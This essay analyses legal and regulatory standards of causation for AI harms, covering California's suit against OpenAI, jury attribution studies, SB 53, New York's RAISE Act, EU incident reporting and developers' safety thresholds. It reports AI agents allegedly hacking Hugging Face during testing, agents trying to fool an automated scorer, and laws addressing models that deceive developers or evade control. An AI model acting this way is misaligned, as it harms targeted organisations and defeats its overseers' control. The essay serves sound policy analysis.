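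California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, filed on 16 November 2026, raises the question of whether a lack of safeguards led to the attack. Few people doubt that OpenAI's agents carried it out. The state alleges that a lack of safeguards did lead to it, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (CalMatters, 2026), and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). To test the causal claim, experts would have to compare the agents' behaviour with and without particular safeguards.

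The state also relies on public nuisance law, which concerns dangers to the public. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Evidence about the probability of future break-ins therefore matters more in this case than in a family's claim over one death. OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

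### When a person's choice comes in between

An action can be a but-for cause of harm even when the harm also depends on another person's decision. If a gunman would not have attacked without a chatbot's encouragement, the encouragement was a but-for cause of the attack, even if he chose freely. But courts also require legal causation, which another person's free choice can rule out.

The UK taskforce compares AI developers with knife manufacturers, who know that criminals may misuse their products but are generally not liable when they do. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce thinks courts will rarely hold a developer responsible for a criminal's misuse unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or the developer could and should have stopped the misuse. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of an AI model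 could do far more widespread damage. Unlike a knife manufacturer, a company that runs its own model can also monitor conversations and block requests.

If the AI acts on its own, the harm doesn't depend on a criminal's choice after the developer's work. The taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Hilbert argues that people make deliberate choices at every stage of building an AI system, from its training objective to its safeguards. Those choices help identify who might be responsible, but a court would still have to decide whether a different choice would have prevented the harm.

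American courts traditionally treated suicide as breaking the chain of causation unless, for example, the defendant had a duty to prevent it or had caused the mental illness that led to it. English courts have made similar exceptions. In *Reeves* (1999), the House of Lords held the police responsible for the suicide of a prisoner they knew to be at risk, but halved the damages because of his part in it. In *Corr* (2008), it held an employer liable for the suicide of a man who had become severely depressed after an accident at work nearly six years earlier.

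Whether a chatbot company resembles the police in *Reeves* is an open question. The company doesn't have custody of its users, but it may have information about their state of mind that jailers usually lack. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning makes it easy to foresee that some users are in danger. Whether the company could foresee danger to a particular user depends on what that person told the chatbot. The chat log may prove what the person said, and it may also show that the chatbot urged them to get help.

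### How ordinary people assign causes

Juries decide many of these questions, and they may not reason as the but-for test requires. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies, each with 50 to about 160 British and American participants. Participants read an invented story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. They then rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, each party's causal role, blame and ability to foresee the outcome, and judged how likely the loss would have been without that party.

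One study varied how much the user had decided. The average causal ratings were:

| Story | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
| User tells the AI to make money; AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI, even though they thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI. Their causal ratings must therefore have reflected something besides the but-for test, probably who had freely decided to do wrong.

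Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack banks. The person's causal rating was about 92, and the AI's was below 30. An AI that made the same choice was rated 80. People seem more willing to see a human than an AI as the source of a harmful act.

Another study added a developer who had either found the danger in testing and released the system anyway or skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer about as causal as a user who had ordered the hacking. When the user had asked only for money, mentioning the developer significantly reduced the user's causal rating but barely changed the AI's. The developer had behaved badly in both stories, so the study didn't test how people would judge a careful one.

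The description of the technology also affected the ratings. In the last study, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's causal rating was 25, compared with 51 when the AI was a single system, although the user had done the same thing in both cases. Lawyers could exploit this by choosing how many parts to divide a system into when they describe it to a jury.

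Carro and Lagnado warn that the results may not apply to other situations. All five studies used stories about bank hacking, and the stories stated facts that the parties in a real case would dispute. Jurors also hear weeks of evidence, receive legal instructions and deliberate together. The findings are therefore better evidence of jurors' initial intuitions than of their verdicts.

### Presumptions and no-fault funds

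If claimants cannot prove causation because the evidence is inside a company's systems, a law can require the company to disprove it. The European Commission proposed a limited version of this rule in its AI Liability Directive, which it later dropped. A claimant who had shown the company's fault could have relied on a presumption that the fault led to the AI's output, but would still have had to prove that the output led to the harm, which is usually the harder link to prove in a suicide case.

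The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have to apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. Under it, a court must presume that a defect caused the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the link is likely. This helps when a company has better evidence than the claimant, but when nobody has the evidence, the presumption settles who loses the case without showing what caused the damage.

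A no-fault fund avoids most individual disputes about causation. Hilbert suggests vaccine regulation as one model for reforming AI liability. Since 1988 the United States has used a tax on each vaccine dose to fund compensation for vaccine injuries. An official table lists injuries and the period within which each must begin. For example, the programme presumes that a seasonal flu vaccine caused Guillain-Barré syndrome if the syndrome began between 3 and 42 days after the injection, unless the government proves another cause. People with unlisted injuries have to prove causation. The fund pays at most $250,000 for a death.

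An AI compensation fund would need a much more specific trigger for payment than a person's death soon after using a chatbot. About 107,000 ChatGPT users would be expected to die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on anyone. Paying each of their families $250,000 would cost almost $27 billion a year. The fund could instead cover deaths that followed conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or explained a method. Even then, it would compensate families for some deaths that would have happened anyway and miss harm from subtler conversations.

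The vaccine table also rests on decades of research into which injuries vaccines can cause, and no comparable research exists for chatbots. A flat tax per user would give developers little reason to make their products safer, since careful and careless companies would pay the same rate. The fund could instead charge each company based on how many harmful conversations independent auditors found, which would be much easier to count than the deaths those conversations caused.

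## What laws and safety frameworks require before harm occurs

Compensation comes after a harm, which is too late for a catastrophe, so California, New York and the European Union also impose duties on AI developers before any harm occurs. Legislators had to decide what connection between a model and a harm triggers a duty, and how certain that connection must be.

### California's "materially contribute"

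California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model "will materially contribute to" a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

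It is easier to show that a model contributed to harm than to show that the harm would not have happened without it. If an expert accomplice would otherwise have given an attacker the same help, the model still contributed, even though it was not a but-for cause. The act does not define "materially", so someone will have to decide whether correcting a single laboratory mistake counts as a material contribution.

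One of the act's exclusions partly restores the comparison with a baseline. Information from a model does not count if the public can find it in "substantially similar form" from a source "other than a foundation model", which roughly means a source that is not a general-purpose AI. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not apply when an agent breaks into a network. Nor does it apply to a model's advice about a photograph of a failed experiment if that advice has no public equivalent. The act also excludes lawful federal activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

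The single-incident condition leaves out harms that happen to one person at a time. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1 percent, about 1,070 more people would die each year. That is over 20 times the act's threshold, but the deaths would be separate incidents.

Other parts of the act set a lower causal standard than contribution. Large developers must set thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", so the capability alone is enough there. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. Most kinds of incident involve actual harm, but one requires only a raised probability of harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

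An incident like the July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have to qualify under that last provision, since it caused no known deaths. The provision does not apply to evaluations designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, so the exception may not help the company. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that try to fool an automated scorer are deceiving their developer.

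### New York's and the EU's reporting duties

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The original concerned "critical harm" to 100 or more people (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as damage "caused or materially enabled" by certain catastrophic scenarios. The earlier bill was narrower than California's law because it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*).

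Whether a harm is probable depends on how many users one considers. In the running example, the model adds 0.04 percentage points to an attempt's chance of success. If each of 10,000 attempts independently had a 0.04 percent chance of succeeding only because of the model, the chance of at least one such success would be

1 − 0.9996¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 98 percent

An extra attack is then a very improbable consequence of helping one attacker and a nearly certain consequence of releasing the model.

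The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its exclusions. The main difference is how soon a developer must report a critical safety incident. It has 72 hours from when it knows enough for "a reasonable belief" that one has occurred, even if it has not confirmed this. A report does not settle causation, because a large developer can still argue later that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible.

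Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and biometrics, to report incidents in which a system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain serious harms. Under the current wording, given in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider must report as soon as it has established "a causal link" or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship, and within 10 days at most.

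The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty partly as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns, and a low standard of proof suits that purpose. One hospital's suspicion about a diagnostic tool is weak evidence, but ten similar reports would justify an investigation. Many suspicions will turn out to be wrong, so the number of reports is not a reliable count of the harms AI caused.

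Providers must also investigate, but until they have told the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This should let experts rerun the system involved.

The duty applies to few systems so far. Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but a July amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), those rules start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

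The most capable general-purpose models come under a separate code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a reasonable suspicion is enough under this code too, so signatories must report serious disruptions of critical infrastructure even if they have not confirmed that their model was responsible. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the commitments cover a model's whole life cycle, including before release.

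### The developers' own thresholds

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave large developers to define their own capability thresholds, which most of the leading companies had already done voluntarily. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, set a much stricter causal standard than either law. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) reports that the policy counted devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths as a catastrophic risk only if a model "directly caused" it and it "would not have occurred without" the model.

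That is a but-for test. Its advantage is that it counts only the harm that withholding the model would prevent, which is four of the 14 successes in the running example. But if two companies release equally capable models and an attacker could have used either, neither model was necessary, so each company could conclude that its own model poses no catastrophic risk. The word "directly" might also exclude most misuse, because a person decides to attack.

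Anthropic later adopted thresholds based on what a model can do. One threshold in its 2025 policy was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework included a threshold for models that could give novices meaningfully more help creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework included a threshold for models that could help actors with modest resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

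| Rule | Causal wording | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act: catastrophic risk | "materially contribute to" | Contribution, with a foreseeable and material risk of it |
| The same laws: developers' thresholds | "could pose a catastrophic risk" | Capability |
| The same laws: deception by a model | "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Raised probability |
| EU AI Act: serious incidents | "causal link" or its "reasonable likelihood" | A causal link, on weak proof |
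| Anthropic, 2023 | "would not have occurred without it" | Necessity |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Significant help to people with basic training | Capability to contribute |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 | Capability, measured as uplift |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Uplift that adds expected harm | Raised probability, weighted by severity |

A company can test whether its model has a dangerous capability before anyone is hurt, but it can't test in advance whether the model was necessary for the harm. However, thresholds that use words like "significantly" are open to interpretation. One company could read the inconclusive laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues as showing that its model is below the threshold, while another could read it as showing that nobody knows whether its model is.

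*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse.

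Stelling and colleagues want companies to state that limit as a probability and a severity, and to derive pairs of thresholds from it, so that when a measure of the model's danger reaches one level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a matching level. For example, a company might decide that once novices with its model complete a certain task twice as often as novices without it, its filters must stop 99 percent of requests for help with that task. If the filters can't do that, the company should pause. An outsider could check whether the company had kept such a promise.

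### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that debates about releasing open-weight models should concern marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add. An analyst should describe the threat, how serious it already is without open models, and how well existing defences deal with it before judging the marginal risk and how easily defenders could respond. A model adds little risk if it only explains what library books already explain, even if its answers look alarming. CSIS sees a similar approach in guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and recommends also asking whether the same capability helps defenders.

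The main objection is that the baseline rises with every release. Suppose regulators accept any model that adds no more than 10 percent to the number of successful attacks, compared with the models already available. The running example starts with ten successes a year. If ten models in a row each add the full 10 percent, the number becomes

10 × 1.1¹⁰ = 26

Every model passed, but successful attacks more than doubled. If the regulators had instead compared each model with the original ten successful attacks and allowed a total increase of 40 percent, they would have stopped the fourth model.

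Competition can have the same effect. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. Each company can correctly say that its rival's model is just as dangerous, even though there would be fewer attacks if both added safeguards.

Defenders of the marginal approach can reply that a company should be judged on what its own decision changes. If thousands of people have already downloaded an equally capable open-weight model, withholding another one prevents almost no attacks and deprives honest users of its benefits. This is a good argument for a single company when nobody can recall the rival model, but it is weaker if the rival could still add safeguards. It doesn't work for a government, which can set rules for every company at once and so needs to know the total increase in risk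 since some fixed point, as well as the increase from the latest model.

OpenAI fixes its baseline by date, using the tools of 2021. California similarly limits the baseline for its information exclusion to sources that are not foundation models. A company therefore can't use the exclusion merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, but the exclusion might apply if someone posts that answer on a public website.

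A fixed baseline also becomes harder to study over time, because by 2030 researchers will struggle to find volunteers who have never learned anything from a chatbot, or a version of the internet without AI-written text. It flags every new model above the threshold, including those that add nothing to what attackers already have. This makes it better for deciding which safeguards the whole industry needs than for deciding whether one more release increases the risk.

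### When weak evidence justifies acting

None of these standards specifies how much evidence a developer needs before paying for a safeguard. Comparing expected losses gives a simple rule. Let q be the probability that the causal link is real, H the harm the safeguard would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the safeguard.

| | Link is real | Link is not real | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the safeguard | C | C | C |
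| Do nothing | H | 0 | q × H |

The table leaves out any harm the safeguard can't prevent, because it happens either way. Adding the safeguard has the lower expected loss if

q × H > C, or equivalently q > C ÷ H

The more harm a safeguard would prevent for its cost, the weaker the evidence needs to be.

Suppose the developer in the running example isn't sure that its model adds four successful attacks a year. A filter would stop two of the four and cost $500,000 a year, including the inconvenience to honest users it blocks by mistake. If each attack costs its victim $1 million, H is $2 million, and the filter is worth adding if the link is more than 25 percent likely to be real. At $100 million per attack, H is $200 million, and the threshold falls to 0.25 percent.

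A developer who puts the probability at 10 percent should therefore skip the filter in the first case and add it in the second. A civil court that required a probability above 50 percent would find the link unproven in both. The court is deciding who should bear a loss that has already happened. Wrongly charging the developer $1 million is about as bad as wrongly leaving the victim $1 million poorer, so the court can reasonably side with whoever is more likely to be right. Before harm occurs, one of the two possible mistakes can be hundreds of times as bad as the other.

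Sometimes it is better to get more evidence first. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million, would prevent $40 million in harm if the link is real, and the probability of that is 30 percent. Adding it now has an expected gain of

(0.3 × 40) − 10 = $2 million

Suppose a study that costs $1.9 million, the price of the laboratory trial, would settle the question. The developer would then add the safeguard only if it is needed, for an expected gain of

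0.3 × (40 − 10) − 1.9 = $7.1 million

So the study should come first, unless waiting for its result would allow more than about $5 million in expected harm. Real studies are worth less than that amount because, like the laboratory trial, they rarely settle the question.

### The case against the rule

If the potential harm H is large enough, the rule justifies almost any precaution with very little evidence. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing $1 trillion in damage is worth $1 million, and it is easy to invent a scenario with a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so whoever picks the number effectively decides whether the precaution is justified.

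The middle half of forecasters' estimates of the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent for 2028. Suppose a safeguard would cut that probability by a tenth, and an outbreak would do $1 trillion in damage. The safeguard would be worth $5 million at the lower probability and $1 billion at the higher one, so if it costs $100 million, it is worth buying only if one believes the forecasts near the top of that range.

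It is more reasonable to require some evidence for each step of the path to harm, such as a trial in which people complete one of the steps, than to give speculative harms no weight. Giving them no weight is the usual remedy, but a developer who did so would ignore every kind of catastrophe that has not happened yet. It is also reasonable to apply the same standard to the harms that precautions might cause. Restricting a model might delay the discovery of a flaw that criminals are about to use, and someone could make that danger sound catastrophic too. If invented stories counted, people could use them to justify either restricting a model or leaving it unrestricted.

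Lost benefits belong in C, and they are easy to underestimate because each user loses so little. If a filter's mistakes cost each of 1.2 billion users ten cents a year, the total is $120 million. Some of the lost benefits would be safety benefits, because a filter that blocked all hacking questions would also block people who use AI to find software flaws or investigate break-ins. CSIS reports that systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown software flaws and produced 11 patches. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days.

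These are reasons to estimate both sides of the inequality honestly, and they often favour a narrow safeguard over a broad one. If checking users' credentials before giving them hacking help prevents most of the harm with a tenth of the burden of a general ban, much weaker evidence can justify the check.

### Who should have to prove it?

When the evidence is poor, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the public has to show that a model is dangerous, a company can avoid producing evidence against itself by running no tests. Requiring the company to show that its model is safe enough gives it a reason to pay for tests, because a lack of evidence then counts against release. The company can usually produce the evidence more cheaply than anyone else because it has the model, the logs and the training data. It also profits from the release, while other people bear much of the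 risk. Drug regulators put the burden on manufacturers for similar reasons.

A company could meet that burden with a safety case, which Stelling and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. The company might argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability, that safeguards prevent harm even if the model has it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

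The strongest argument against requiring proof of safety in advance is that nobody can prove a very rare event will never happen. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 10 million trials takes about 30 million trials without a failure. Requiring proof that a model will never contribute to a catastrophe would therefore ban every model. It could also favour rich companies that can afford the tests, and push users towards developers in countries without such rules.

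The burden can be lighter, and the same inequality can set it if C also includes the benefits lost by delaying a release. A company would have to show that the probability of a causal link is below C ÷ H. This is easy for a model that could only help shoplifters and hard for one that might help people make a pathogen. The findings in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act express a similar idea, calling for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

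Neither California's law nor New York's RAISE Act makes that a condition of release. Cooley describes both as focused on transparency and reporting rather than on restricting deployment. Large developers have to publish a framework and follow it, and New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As long as companies write their own thresholds, the law gives them a reason to keep them vague, because a promise to "consider" pausing "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to pause above a stated level of risk.
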